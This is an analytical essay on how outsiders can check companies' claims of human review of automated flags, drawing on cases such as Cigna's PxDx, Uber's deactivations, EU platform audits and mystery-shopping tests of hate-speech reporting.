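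Cigna's health plans said that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California held in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) that Cigna could not keep this promise by having an algorithm decide and a medical director merely push "the button". At this stage the judge had to assume that the patients' allegations were true, so the ruling doesn't establish what Cigna's doctors did.

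That may take years to settle. By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), and the trial was set for November 2027, more than four years after the suit began. Three of the six original plaintiffs couldn't show that PxDx had handled their claims. A Cigna medical officer said their files contained none of the letters that go with a PxDx denial, and the plaintiffs had no evidence to the contrary. A ChatGPT user would usually have even less evidence, since a dismissed flag produces no letter.

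### Robo-signing

In many US states, a lender that wants to foreclose on a home gives the court a sworn statement from someone who knows the borrower's file. In 2010, the public learned that employees of several large mortgage companies had been signing these statements in bulk without checking the files, a practice known as robo-signing. Homeowners' lawyers uncovered much of this by questioning the signers under oath about how they worked.

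The sworn check was meant to find borrowers who were not behind on their payments, so it mattered even if most borrowers were behind, as lenders argued. Lying under oath is a crime, but that did not stop the practice, so a reviewer's click or signature is weak evidence that they read the flagged material.

### Uber's risk team

European data protection law restricts decisions that seriously affect people and rest solely on automated processing. Four drivers used this law to challenge Uber, which had deactivated their accounts for alleged fraud. Uber replied that the software only raised a suspicion. According to *Uber judgment*, a summary by the law firm BDK Advokati, two members of Uber's risk team then made the decision, under internal rules requiring them to consider facts beyond the software's output.

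A lower court had accepted that people were involved, but on 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in the case of three of the drivers. It ruled that Uber hadn't shown that the review was "much more than a purely symbolic act" (quoted in TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling*) and hadn't made clear what qualifications and knowledge the reviewers had. The court also saw no evidence that Uber had contacted these drivers. Uber said afterwards that the court had failed to recognise its "meaningful human review".

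The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed him or her before the deactivation, which made real human involvement plausible. An interview is good evidence partly because someone outside the company took part and could deny that it happened. A reviewer who messages a user or phones a trusted contact leaves similar evidence, but one who dismisses a flag usually doesn't.

The court found only that Uber had failed to prove meaningful review of the three files, not that nobody had read them. An AI company could accept the same burden of proof for its own claims.

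In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million over deactivations between 2018 and 2022. *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement from CNIL, the French regulator that worked on the case, refers to a "complete absence of human intervention", so this fine concerned missing reviews rather than symbolic ones. Uber said it would appeal and that it had never automated permanent deactivations, as Sterling reported in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (2026).

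### Time spent on each case

An outsider with access to an AI company's records can start by checking how long each reviewer took to decide on a flag after opening it. At 250 words a minute, a 3,000-word conversation takes 12 minutes to read, so a reviewer who decides in eight seconds hasn't read all of it.

A quick decision may still be right, because a reviewer can often recognise song lyrics or the twentieth report of the same joke from a single line. Looking separately at serious flags on long conversations is therefore more useful than averaging all flags. The checker can also see whether decision times rise with the length of the conversation, as they should if people are reading, and whether one account decided dozens of flags in the same second.

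Measuring time also changes how people work. Cigna sent its doctors a monthly scorecard showing how fast they cleared PxDx cases, and reviewers who get such a scorecard may hurry. If a company sets a minimum time instead, reviewers can leave a flag open until the time has passed and then dismiss it unread. Very short times can therefore show that nobody read a long conversation, but a long time doesn't show that the reviewer read it.

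### How often reviewers overrule the software

Suppose the software recommends an outcome for 1,000 flags and the reviewers overturn two. Either the software is very accurate or the reviewers are following it blindly. To find out which, the checker can ask outside experts to judge a random sample of the flags without seeing the recommendations. If the experts find that the software is wrong 4% of the time, it made about 40 mistakes across all 1,000 flags, and the reviewers corrected at most two.

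The company could also hide the software's recommendation on a random tenth of the flags. If reviewers dismiss 99% of the flags marked "low risk" when they can see the mark, but only 90% when they can't, the mark is changing the decision in at least 9% of these cases. This would show how much reviewers rely on the software, but not which decisions were better, since the software may have detected something the reviewers missed.

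Appeals can also expose bad decisions. ProPublica later reported that members of Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans, private plans within a US government programme, appealed about one in five refusals to authorise a procedure in advance. About 80% of those appeals succeeded. If every successful appeal corrected a mistake, at least 16% of the refusals were wrong. These refusals were not PxDx denials, which Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal.

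Appeals work less well for flags because they miss dismissals, the decisions on which a checker most needs a second opinion. A banned user can object, but nobody appeals when a reviewer dismisses a flag, since the person at risk doesn't know about it.

### Whether independent reviewers agree

The second opinion has to come from someone who can't see the first decision or the software's recommendation, because two people who both follow the software will agree perfectly.

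They also need to be independent of the company. One patient in ProPublica's investigation, a physician, appealed after Cigna refused to pay for a $350 vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal. An outside doctor then read the medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid.

High agreement can be misleading when most flags are false alarms. If two reviewers each dismiss 95% of flags at random, without reading anything, they will still agree 90.5% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²). A common correction, Cohen's kappa, measures how far agreement exceeds this chance level:

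κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the reviewers agree on 96% of flags, kappa is (0.96 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. That is much weaker agreement than 96% suggests. But a low kappa doesn't prove that anyone failed to read the flags, because careful people can disagree about ambiguous threats or vague rules.

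### Who the reviewers are and what they may decide

Payroll and contractor records can show whether there were enough staff, and can also connect each reviewer's account to a person and a shift. If decisions come from one account for 20 hours without a break, a program or several people are probably using it. Contracts can show whether the company pays reviewers per decision, which would reward them for clicking quickly.

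A reviewer also needs the power to decide. European guidelines on automated decisions say a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the outcome, as Metikoš (2023) explains in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a commentary on the Uber ruling. For flags, this means the reviewer needs access to the surrounding conversation, enough training to understand it, and permission to act.

A checker can ask for cases in which an ordinary reviewer disagreed with the software and the reviewer's decision stood. Private interviews with reviewers would also help, because the mortgage signers revealed so much under questioning. After the Tumbler Ridge account was flagged, OpenAI's employees debated whether to tell the police, but its leaders made the decision. A company whose reviewers can only recommend contacting the police shouldn't count their recommendation as the final decision.

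### Known-answer cases

Airports test their screeners' attention with a method called threat image projection. The X-ray machine occasionally inserts a stored picture of a weapon or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener reports it, the machine shows that it was a test. If the screener lets the bag through, the machine records a miss. Over time, the airport can calculate each screener's detection rate, which it couldn't do from real bombs because they are far too rare.

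A checker could slip conversations into a review queue in the same way, after experts have agreed on the right decision for each. The most revealing test would be a dangerous conversation with a false "low risk" recommendation attached. A reviewer who follows the software will dismiss the conversation, even though reading it should reveal the danger. To test whether a language model is writing the decisions, the checker could attach a fluent draft that gets an important fact wrong and see whether the reviewer signs it.

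A few such cases can expose a reviewer who reads nothing, but showing that reviewers read nearly everything takes more cases. If they catch ten out of ten, the checker can say with 95% confidence only that they would miss fewer than 26% of similar cases. Catching 59 out of 59 lowers that limit to 5%.

Testing reviewers with invented cases requires some precautions. Someone has to stop a reviewer's decision on an invented threat from reaching the police. The review team's managers shouldn't know which cases are invented, and the cases need realistic account histories, or reviewers will learn to recognise them. Because the invented cases enter the queue directly, they don't test whether the software would have flagged the conversation. Checking that requires test cases sent from outside.

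Known-answer cases can also make reviewers look better than they are. In laboratory experiments published in 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to find tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed a much larger share of the tools when 1% of the pictures contained one than when half did. People who rarely find anything tend to give up sooner and need more convincing before they report a target. Later experiments found that some of the misses were hasty key presses, which volunteers corrected when given the chance.

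The effect on flag reviewers could be larger or smaller, because reading a conversation is different from searching a picture. But if real threats make up 0.1% of a queue and a checker adds enough invented ones to raise the share of threats to 5%, reviewers may become more alert during the test than they normally are. Airports avoid some of this problem by running tests all the time. An AI company could do the same, and the extra alertness would then be a benefit.

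### The case for letting software close flags

These tests check whether a person reviewed each flag, but having people review every flag may not be sensible. Cigna defends PxDx partly by saying that it approves correctly coded claims automatically, so patients don't have to wait for a doctor, but the patients are suing over the denials. Muney argued that having doctors examine every rejection would require hiring many more doctors and raise the cost of medicine.

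A similar argument is stronger for AI companies because of their scale. OpenAI's monitor for its coding agents went through tens of millions of trajectories in five months and left staff with about 1,000 moderate alerts. Reading even ten million trajectories at a minute each would have taken about 200 people working full time for those five months.

For flags, the choice depends on how many dangerous cases the software wrongly closes and how many additional ones human reviewers catch when they have time to read. In this invented example, a company receives 100,000 flags in a month, 1,000 of them dangerous, and has 1,000 hours of reviewing time.

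| | People review every flag | Software closes 90,000 flags first |
|---|---|---|
| Time per flag | 36 seconds | 6 minutes |
| Dangerous flags that reach a person | 1,000 | 900 |
| Share of those the reviewers recognise | 70% | 95% |
| Dangerous flags caught | 700 | 855 |

With these figures, the company protects more people by not reviewing every flag. Triage also raises the share of dangerous flags in the reviewers' queue from 1% to 9%, which should help if the findings on rare targets apply here. The advantage disappears if the software passes on fewer than about 74% of the dangerous flags, because even careful reviewers would then catch fewer than 700.

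A company whose software closes some flags without human review couldn't truthfully say that a human reviews every flag. It could report how many flags the software closed and let a checker test whether it closed the right ones.

An ordinary random sample would be a poor test of whether the software closed dangerous flags. If a checker reads 299 of the 90,000 closed flags and finds nothing dangerous, the result rules out only a rate of 1% (900 flags) or more. The software could have closed most of the 1,000 dangerous flags and still passed.

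Known-answer cases are more efficient here because every one of them is dangerous. If the checker runs 59 of them through the software and the software sends all 59 to a person, the checker can be 95% confident that the software wrongly closes fewer than 5% of cases like these. Real users may write threats that look nothing like the checker's examples, so people would still need to read some of the closed flags to find out what the software misses.

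## What does an auditor's attestation establish?

Most of the checks described so far need access to conversations, staff and internal systems, which a company won't give to the public. It might give that access to an accounting firm that promises confidentiality, tests the company's claim and signs an opinion on it, which accountants call an attestation. Technology companies already buy attestations about their security, and the EU's Digital Services Act makes the largest online services pay for a yearly audit of their compliance with it.

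A reader of such an opinion relies on the auditor instead of the company. That is an improvement only if the auditor tested the right thing and was free to report a bad result.

### From statement to opinion

In an attestation, management measures the company's performance and puts the result in a written statement, which the auditor then checks. In a direct engagement, the auditor does the measuring, as AUASB, Australia's standards board for auditors, explains. Both kinds need criteria, the rules for what counts. If the invented company states that reviewers decided at least 99% of October's 12,400 flags within 60 minutes, the criteria include its definitions of a flag, a decision and the start of the clock.

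The auditor inspects records, questions staff, repeats calculations and takes samples. A clean opinion means the auditor found the statement correct "in all material respects", that is, free of errors large enough to mislead a reader. A qualified opinion accepts the statement apart from a particular problem, and an adverse opinion rejects it. If the auditor can't get enough evidence to decide, they issue a disclaimer of opinion. The audit report that X (2025) published under the DSA has the usual parts: the auditor's report, a statement by X's management, and an appendix listing the tests and their results.

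Auditors also offer two levels of confidence, which the *Glossary* (2009) of the IAASB, the body that sets international auditing standards, calls reasonable and limited assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor does enough work to say that the statement is correct. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work and says only that they found nothing to suggest the statement is wrong.

For the one-hour claim, limited assurance might involve interviewing the head of the review team, recalculating the monthly figure and asking about anything odd. That would probably catch a spreadsheet error, but not a hidden second list like the one in Phoenix. A company could call its claim "independently assured" at either level of assurance, so the level matters a good deal. The DSA audits require reasonable assurance. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026), a study of the first 19 audit reports,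 calls this a remarkably high standard for such complex systems, with few precedents outside financial accounts.

### What a SOC 2 report covers

The attestation technology companies most often show their customers is probably a SOC 2 report. According to the Journal of Accountancy, it contains a description of the company's system, management's assertion about it and an accountant's opinion. It covers controls, which are the procedures and software settings meant to keep the system working properly, in up to five areas: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A company can therefore have a good SOC 2 report that doesn't mention flags.

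An auditor can issue two types of report. In a Type 1 report, the auditor examines whether the company has designed suitable controls and put them in place on a given date. In a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period, usually several months, by taking random samples, as the audit firm Wolf & Company explains in *SOC Report Testing Expectations for a Type 1 & Type 2 Report*. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, gives the example of an auditor who picks some former employees from a full list and checks the tickets to see whether the company cut off their access on time.

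Even a Type 2 report on the review team might not settle the one-hour claim. If the control is an alert that goes off when a flag has waited 45 minutes, the alert could work every time while overloaded reviewers miss the deadline. DigiCert's logs missed their deadline even though its alerts worked.

| Engagement | What the auditor would test | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type 1 | On 31 October the company had a staff rota and a 45-minute alert | The alert may never have worked before |
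| SOC 2 Type 2 | The rota and the alert worked from May to October | Reviewers may have decided flags late despite the alerts |
| Attestation of response times | Reviewers decided 99% of October's flags within an hour | The decisions may have been careless |

### Testing the one-hour claim

An auditor hired to attest to the invented company's response times would begin by following a few flags from the detector to the final decision, to learn where the company records each time and who can change it. The auditor should object at this stage if the criteria count response time only until a reviewer opens a flag, because an auditor who accepts that definition can later give a clean opinion that is accurate even though the figure is misleading.

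Next, the auditor has to find out whether any flags are missing from the company's list of 12,400 for October. Watching an engineer extract the list from the database is safer than accepting a spreadsheet by email. The auditor would then match the list against the detector's output and look closely at flags from the last hours of September and October, since a company could improve one month's result by moving late flags into another.

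Auditors usually test controls before individual cases. The important controls here stop staff from editing times, deleting flags or relabelling late flags as duplicates. The auditor would ask who has permission to do these things, read the logs of past changes, and perhaps have an employee who lacks that permission try to make such a change.

Software can calculate all 12,400 response times in seconds, so the auditor doesn't need to sample the arithmetic. Suppose it finds that 110 flags took more than an hour and none took more than three. The company has then kept its promise, with 99.1% on time, but 15 more late flags would have broken it.

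To test whether the recorded times are true, the auditor picks 300 of the 12,290 flags that appear to be on time and compares each with other evidence, such as the reviewer's login records and the time of any account suspension. In three cases, the reviewer opened the conversation only after the recorded time of the decision. If the same share of all the on-time flags were false, about 123 would be suspect, and counting those as late would lower the on-time rate to 98.1%. The auditor would have to investigate further and couldn't give a clean opinion on the evidence so far.

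If all 300 checks were clean, the company might still have missed its target. With exactly 15 false times among the 12,290, a sample of 300 has a 69% chance of containing none of them. This is why the controls matter so much. If the auditor can show that software sets every time and that nobody can change it, a modest sample is much more convincing. After a good result, the opinion might read:

> In our opinion, management's statement that reviewers decided at least 99% of October's flags within 60 minutes, and all of them within three hours, is correct in all material respects under the criteria in Appendix A.

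The attestation doesn't cover November, or conversations that the software failed to flag. It doesn't establish whether the reviewers made good decisions, unless the criteria say what a proper review involves and the auditor tested for it. It also allows some error, because the auditor decides what is material. If the statement had been about "every flag", an auditor might have considered five late ones too few to matter, though the family of someone harmed after one of them would disagree.

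A short opinion also leaves out the exceptions. To be more credible, a company could publish the full list of tests alongside it, including the sample sizes and each failure.

### Europe's audits of large platforms

The nearest legal precedent is Article 37 of the DSA, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*. It requires very large platforms and search engines to undergo independent audits at least once a year, at their own expense. The audits test how platforms handle reports of illegal content and user complaints, for which the law requires decisions that are "timely" or come "without undue delay". They don't cover promises about flags.

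Auditors have been willing to report delays. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares 23 reports from the second round. Platforms did worst on the duty to promptly tell people who report content what the platform decided and how to challenge the decision. Auditors gave a negative opinion on this duty in 43% of cases, up from 15% a year earlier. Negative opinions on complaint handling were also mostly about delays. KPMG audits some of these platforms itself, so it isn't a neutral judge of the audits, but it has little reason to exaggerate its clients' failures.

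Platforms that suspect a crime threatening someone's life or safety must promptly notify the authorities, a duty very close to the problem of dangerous conversations. Auditors found significant delays in escalating these cases, keyword lists too narrow to detect threats, and manual sorting that slowed the response. But only about 5% of opinions on this duty were negative, which suggests that auditors often described such problems in comments and still judged the platform compliant.

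The overall opinions are much less useful. Zornetta explains that one negative conclusion on any duty makes the whole opinion negative. In the second round, 19 of the 23 services got a negative overall opinion, although 79% of the opinions on individual duties were positive and 6% were negative. A headline that a company "failed its audit" could therefore mean that it was late to summarize its terms and conditions or that it had a backlog in handling death threats.

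### What the auditors could not assess

Some platforms didn't have records good enough to audit. Zornetta found that Deloitte could not reach a conclusion on LinkedIn's basic transparency reporting in the first round because LinkedIn had no documented inventory of the systems and processes behind its figures. Those systems were too complex for Deloitte to design another way to check them. At Booking.com, auditors reached no conclusion on 30 of 80 obligations.

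Zalando, an online clothing shop, had better data, but when its auditors applied the company's own method to its internal records, they got different numbers from the ones it had published. This is a good argument for attestation, because the recalculation was simple but no outsider could have done it without those records.

EY left a larger gap at Facebook, where it gave no opinion on several duties concerning notices and complaints. Its reason was that the European Commission was investigating those duties and might find contrary evidence. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, argues that the law doesn't allow auditors to skip a duty for this reason, and that an investigation makes an audit more useful. EY also reported that Facebook had cooperated fully, so EY can't have lacked access.

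EY's caution is understandable but not very helpful. An auditor who contradicts a regulator risks looking foolish later. FTI Consulting took that risk when it found that X gave researchers the data access the law requires, because the Commission had reached the opposite conclusion in its preliminary charges. But the Commission later accused Meta of using misleading design that made it harder to report content, according to heise online's *EU Commission Accuses Meta of Insufficient Complaint Reporting Systems*, and readers of EY's audit had learned nothing about whether these systems worked.

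In the second round of audits, the same problem led to inconsistent results. KPMG notes that Facebook's and Instagram's auditors gave no overall opinion because of ongoing investigations, while X's auditor gave a negative one despite giving no negative opinion on any single duty.

Several auditors also declined to judge the platforms' software. In its report on YouTube, EY gave no opinion on the "design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems", and Holznagel found similar statements by KPMG and Deloitte. If an attestation about flags made the same exclusion, it would not cover the detector.

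### Who writes the criteria

When EY audited Facebook, it mostly used the wording of the law as its criteria and added management's own definitions where they existed. Under its contract with Meta, EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation. Facebook had defined "timely" and "without undue delay" for complaints as 72 hours, so EY would have compared Facebook's performance against that standard. Facebook had no definition of "without undue delay" for reports from trusted flaggers, expert organisations whose notices platforms must handle first.

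Claire Pershan of the Mozilla Foundation, whom Zornetta quotes, compared this to companies supplying the "answer key against which auditors will grade their homework". Zornetta blames the Commission's rules, which set no common benchmarks and no threshold for how large an error must be to count as material. Large audit firms had warned that leaving the criteria to auditors would make the results hard to compare. Holznagel thinks that the rules are workable but the auditors are too timid, and that they should decide for themselves what the law requires, even if different auditors reach different answers, as courts do.

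Zornetta's position seems stronger for response times. Deciding whether a design is "misleading" takes judgement, but a written rule can specify when the clock starts and stops. If a regulator or standards body set one such rule for all AI companies, the companies' results would be comparable and auditors would have less to negotiate with their clients.

Wikipedia's results illustrate how much audits can vary without shared standards. In the first round, its auditor, Holistic AI, found it in compliance with all 77 obligations that applied. In the second, it had the highest share of negative opinions of any service in KPMG's comparison. A change that large in one year probably has more to do with how the auditors worked than with a decline in Wikipedia's compliance.

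Testing also varied in depth. According to Zornetta, most first-round auditors relied heavily on the platforms' own documents, and few compared the published reports with the EU's database of moderation decisions. Holznagel quotes an EY test of whether Facebook confirms receipt of reports. EY inspected "a submission" and found that the confirmation arrived without undue delay. If EY inspected only one submission, the test shows that the system can send a confirmation but gives almost no evidence of how often it does.

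### ChatGPT's first audit

ChatGPT falls under these rules, along with 27 other services, because it has been designated a very large search engine, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026). The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) reports that OpenAI had declared 159.1 million.

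Two of the six services that joined the list in 2024 had still not published their first audit report by December 2025. ChatGPT's extra duties apply only from around the start of 2027, so its first report is unlikely to appear before the end of that year.

An attestation may also cover only some of the obligations. In the first round, auditors considered 34 obligations applicable to Google Search and 32 to Bing, compared with 66 for Facebook. KPMG's percentages for notices and complaints fit a total of 21 platforms, so the two search engines were apparently not among the services audited on those duties. ChatGPT's auditor might not examine those duties either, unless the Commission decides that parts of ChatGPT count as something other than a search engine.

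Article 37 covers legal duties and commitments under official codes of conduct, and OpenAI's aim of reviewing Trusted Contact notifications in under an hour is neither. But very large services must also assess and reduce the serious risks they create, and auditors have to analyse whether their measures are effective. If OpenAI lists human review of self-harm flags as one of its measures, an auditor would have good reason to ask how long the reviews take. It is less certain that the auditor would test those times, since Holznagel found that most first-round auditors looked at how platforms had assessed their risks and didn't form their own view of the risks.

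### Who pays the auditor

OpenAI will choose and pay its DSA auditor, as other companies do. The law contains some protection against favouritism. Zornetta lists rules that bar auditors from selling the company other services in the year before the audit, working for it for more than ten years in a row, or accepting fees that depend on the result. These rules don't remove the auditor's interest in being hired again the next year.

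The best evidence on how much that interest matters comes from a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compared plants that continued to choose and pay their auditors with a randomly selected group under a new system. The new system assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated some of the measurements to check them, and in the second year auditors earned more for being accurate.

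Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, a harmful form of air pollution, when 59% actually did, according to a summary of the trial by Duflo and colleagues. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, like the ambulance times just under eight minutes. Under the new system, auditors reported more truthfully, and far fewer plants passed when they should have failed. The plants also polluted less, presumably because they could no longer count on a favourable report.

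The trial changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the payment system and how much from the repeat measurements. It also took place in a market that the researchers describe as largely corrupted. A global accounting firm has a reputation to lose and might behave better than a small environmental auditor, though it also has more to gain from keeping a client as large as Google.

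Some of the design would be hard to apply to AI companies. Gujarat had many plants and many auditors, but only a few firms seem able to carry out a DSA audit, and EY did about half of the first 19. Random assignment is less useful when there are only three or four auditors and some are ineligible because they already advise the company. The repeat checks would be easier to apply. A regulator could hire a different team to re-examine 50 of the flags the auditor had passed, without telling the auditor in advance which ones.

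### Reports without real tests

Customers who ask a supplier for a SOC 2 report often just need a document to keep on file, which creates demand for cheap reports. In *Boardroom*, a column for internal auditors, Kelly (2026) warned company boards in June about "audit mills" that sell easy assurance at a low price.

The most serious recent allegations concern Delve, an American start-up that automates the preparation of compliance reports. In March 2026, an anonymous writer who claimed to work for one of its clients published *Delve* (deepdelver, 2026), which alleges that the company faked evidence, wrote the auditors' conclusions and passed the reports to firms that simply signed them. *The Delve Scandal* (Captain Compliance, 2026) repeats the writer's claim that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports contained the same text. Captain Compliance sells compliance products itself, so it gains from a competitor's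 trouble.

Delve replied that its templates are only a starting point, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* (2026). Some shared wording is normal in audit reports, so identical text doesn't prove that nobody did any testing. But conclusions written before the tests would make the reports worthless. The start-up investor Y Combinator asked Delve to leave its program in April over the matter.

Delve told Inc. in January that it had more than 1,000 customers, and some of them may have believed their reports were sound. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) points out that those who relied on a flawed certificate may bear the legal risk. An outsider reading an attestation about response times should therefore look for details that a template couldn't supply, such as the number of flags, the test dates, the systems the auditor compared and the exceptions.

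In October 2026 the AICPA, the American accountants' body behind SOC 2, announced a new assurance certification for AI systems with an insurance-focused company (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*).

### Entrust and the public record of failures

An audit can work alongside another source of evidence, as it does for web certificate authorities. Browser makers require these companies to have regular independent audits. Industry rules also set deadlines for revoking faulty certificates, and an authority that breaks the rules must publish an incident report explaining what went wrong and what it will change.

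Entrust was a long-established authority in this system. In June 2024, Google (2024) announced that Chrome would stop trusting new Entrust certificates that November. Google cited six years of "compliance failures, unmet improvement commitments" and a lack of measurable progress after publicly disclosed incidents. TechRadar's *Google Chrome is dropping support for a key privacy system* reports that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had documented problems with Entrust's certificates several weeks earlier.

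Google based its decision on the pattern across these incidents. A yearly opinion is poorly suited to revealing such a pattern because it covers a single period, and a company can correct every fault the auditor finds and then make a similar mistake the next year. The incident reports stayed online with their dates and promises, so anyone could see which promises Entrust had broken.

An AI company could publish a short incident report, without personal details, each time a serious flag waited longer than the company's stated maximum. An auditor could attest that the list of incidents was complete, which is a narrower task than judging the whole review process and probably a more reliable one. But the auditor would have to do more of the checking than in the certificate system, because outsiders can't see late flags.

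## What can secret test cases show?

In a secret test, a checker plants a case that ought to raise a flag, notes when they sent it, and waits for an outside sign that the company has acted, such as a notice on the screen, a ban or an alert on a parent's phone. The staff who handle the case don't know that it is a test. Unlike an audit, which relies mostly on the company's own records and happens when the company expects it, a secret test needs no records and can be sent at any time, day or night. Retailers have long checked their own shops this way, which is why people also call it mystery shopping. Researchers similarly phone doctors' offices, posing as new patients, to find out how soon they could get an appointment.

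The time between a tester's message and a response visible outside the company includes detection, waiting in the queue, review and action. Suppose a company has a person review every alert before it goes out. If an alert arrives 50 minutes after the tester's message, the reviewer must have decided within those 50 minutes. If it arrives after five hours, the tester can't tell which step was slow.

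Some testers tell the company nothing, as a journalist would, and see how it treats an ordinary user. Others arrange the test with the company's board or a regulator, who keep it secret from the reviewers and can open the company's records for inspection afterwards.

### Europe's hate speech tests

The closest precedent concerns social media. In May 2016 Facebook, Twitter, Microsoft and YouTube signed a voluntary code, promoted by the European Commission, agreeing to review most reports of hate speech within 24 hours. *The role of civil society organisations in co-regulating online hate speech* (Michalon, 2025) describes how the Commission tested this promise. For about six weeks in each round, civil society organisations posed as ordinary users and reported posts. If a platform ignored a report, they sent it again through a channel reserved for trusted flaggers. They recorded each response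 and passed the data to the Commission.

Results improved quickly at first. Platforms reviewed 40% of the notices within 24 hours in the first round in 2016 and 90% in the results published in 2020, according to eucrim's *Commission Satisfaction with Application of Code of Conduct*. The 2020 results were based on 4,364 notices that 39 organisations sent over six weeks in late 2019, according to the European Commission's *Countering illegal hate speech online* (2020).

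The European Commission's *Countering illegal hate speech online* (2022) shows that the share reviewed within 24 hours then fell to 81% in 2021 and 64.4% in 2022. In the 2022 round, 36 organisations sent 3,634 notices. Platforms reviewed another 12.7% within 48 hours and 21.5% within a week, and the remaining 1.4% took longer. TikTok reviewed 91.7% within 24 hours and Twitter 54.3%. Every platform except TikTok did worse than the year before, so a change in which platforms received the most notices can't fully explain the fall. But no platform broke its promise, because the code required them to review only a majority of notices within 24 hours.

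The organisations reported real posts, so they weren't distracting reviewers with invented ones. They could also see many of the outcomes without a reply, because anyone can see that a post has gone. In 2022, YouTube replied to only 13.5% of the notices but removed 90.4% of the reported posts. If a platform read a notice, left the post up and didn't reply, the tester had nothing to time. The rounds also began with a report from outside, so they didn't test whether the platforms' own software would have found the posts.

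### When companies know a test is on

The Commission gave the platforms a rough timeframe for the tests but not exact dates. Several organisations told Michalon that platforms could also recognise a test from unusual patterns of reports. One participant said that "no one takes sick leave or goes on holidays" in the relevant departments during the testing period. A Commission official conceded that companies were probably aware of the tests but disputed that this changed how they handled hate speech.

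To find out, some of the organisations ran their own rounds at other times, with EU money and much the same method. One project, sCAN, found that, with few exceptions, platforms removed a larger share of reported content within 24 hours during the official rounds, sometimes much larger. Another group reached a similar conclusion in 2021. From January 2023, a network of organisations tested five platforms continuously, with about 1,700 to 7,200 cases for each platform. Most platforms fell well short of the code.

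These comparisons are imperfect because the unofficial rounds often covered fewer countries and took place at different times, and the organisations campaign against hate speech, so they may not mind if a platform does badly. But the comparisons all suggest that the official figures are closer to a platform's best performance than to its usual one.

Unannounced tests also revealed differences between countries that a tester working only in English would have missed. In a project called OpCode, platforms assessed 98% of the reports sent from Estonia and Slovakia but only 2% of those from Romania. The samples were small (48, 122 and 100 reports), but chance can't explain a gap that wide.

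Removal rates also depended on the reporting channel. In 2022, the rate was 25.4 percentage points higher for posts reported by trusted flaggers than for posts reported by ordinary users. A tester should therefore report as an ordinary user when checking an AI company's claim about ordinary users.

### What the revised code changed

A revised code of conduct became part of the Digital Services Act framework in January 2025. The European Commission's *First results published under the revised Code of Conduct* (2026) calls the monitoring a "mystery shopping" exercise, which lasts up to six weeks. Platforms must review at least 50% of the notices within 24 hours. The first round ran from early November to mid-December 2025. All the signatories had agreed to take part, but only Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube received relevant notices.

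Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published Tiktok's assessment under code of conduct* (2026) reports that platforms reviewed 57.7% of 3,356 notices within 24 hours, enough to pass. The Commission warns against comparing this with earlier rounds because the method changed significantly. INACH, the network that coordinated the exercise, nevertheless states in its report *ME 2026* that response times have generally improved. The published totals don't support that, since the 2022 figure was higher, at 64.4%, and the change of method makes it unsafe to conclude that response times either improved or worsened.

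All the tested platforms except X disputed a significant share of the cases or classed them as errors, often because the organisations had used the wrong reporting channel. TikTok received 362 notices, of which 241 counted as valid. It reviewed about 89% or 90% within 24 hours, depending on the channel. If those percentages cover only the valid notices, the share of all 362 reviewed in time could be as low as 60% or so, assuming TikTok reviewed none of the others in time. A platform can fairly object to notices sent through the wrong channel, but when a third of the cases are excluded, the rules for excluding them can affect the result more than the reviewers' speed does.

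### A disputed phone call

US Medicare uses test calls to check private insurers. An insurer's call centre must have an interpreter available within eight minutes for 80% of the calls that need one. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, has people phone in foreign languages to test this, and the results count towards the star ratings that customers see when they choose a plan.

The US District Court for the Eastern District of Texas described a test call in French that led to a lawsuit, *UnitedHealthcare Benefits of Texas v. Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services* (2024). The tester reached a representative at UnitedHealthcare's call centre and heard a voice that cut out at once. Fifteen seconds later the tester said "Hello?" and then waited in silence until the call centre hung up after about eight minutes. CMS scored the call as a failure. It was UnitedHealthcare's only failed foreign-language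 call that counted, but a single failure rules out five stars on this measure. This lowered the overall rating of several plans by half a star.

The company alleged that the lower ratings cost it $190 million in bonus payments, according to Becker's *CMS ups UnitedHealth, Centene star ratings after court challenges*. In November 2024 the judge ordered CMS to recalculate the ratings without the call. CMS's published guidelines required the tester to ask an introductory question once connected, and the call passed if the representative said yes within eight minutes. The tester never asked the question. CMS argued that the tester believed the call was on hold and that nobody should have to question a silent line. This seems reasonable, but the judge held that CMS had to follow the rules it had written. CMS then raised two UnitedHealthcare contracts from 4.5 stars to five. It also planned to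 appeal, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Medicare Agency to Appeal UnitedHealth ‘Star Rating’ Decision* (2025).

The judge also found that CMS had unlawfully let private contractors evaluate the calls and recommend the outcomes. This part of the ruling may not last, because it relied on an appeals court decision that the Supreme Court reversed in 2025.

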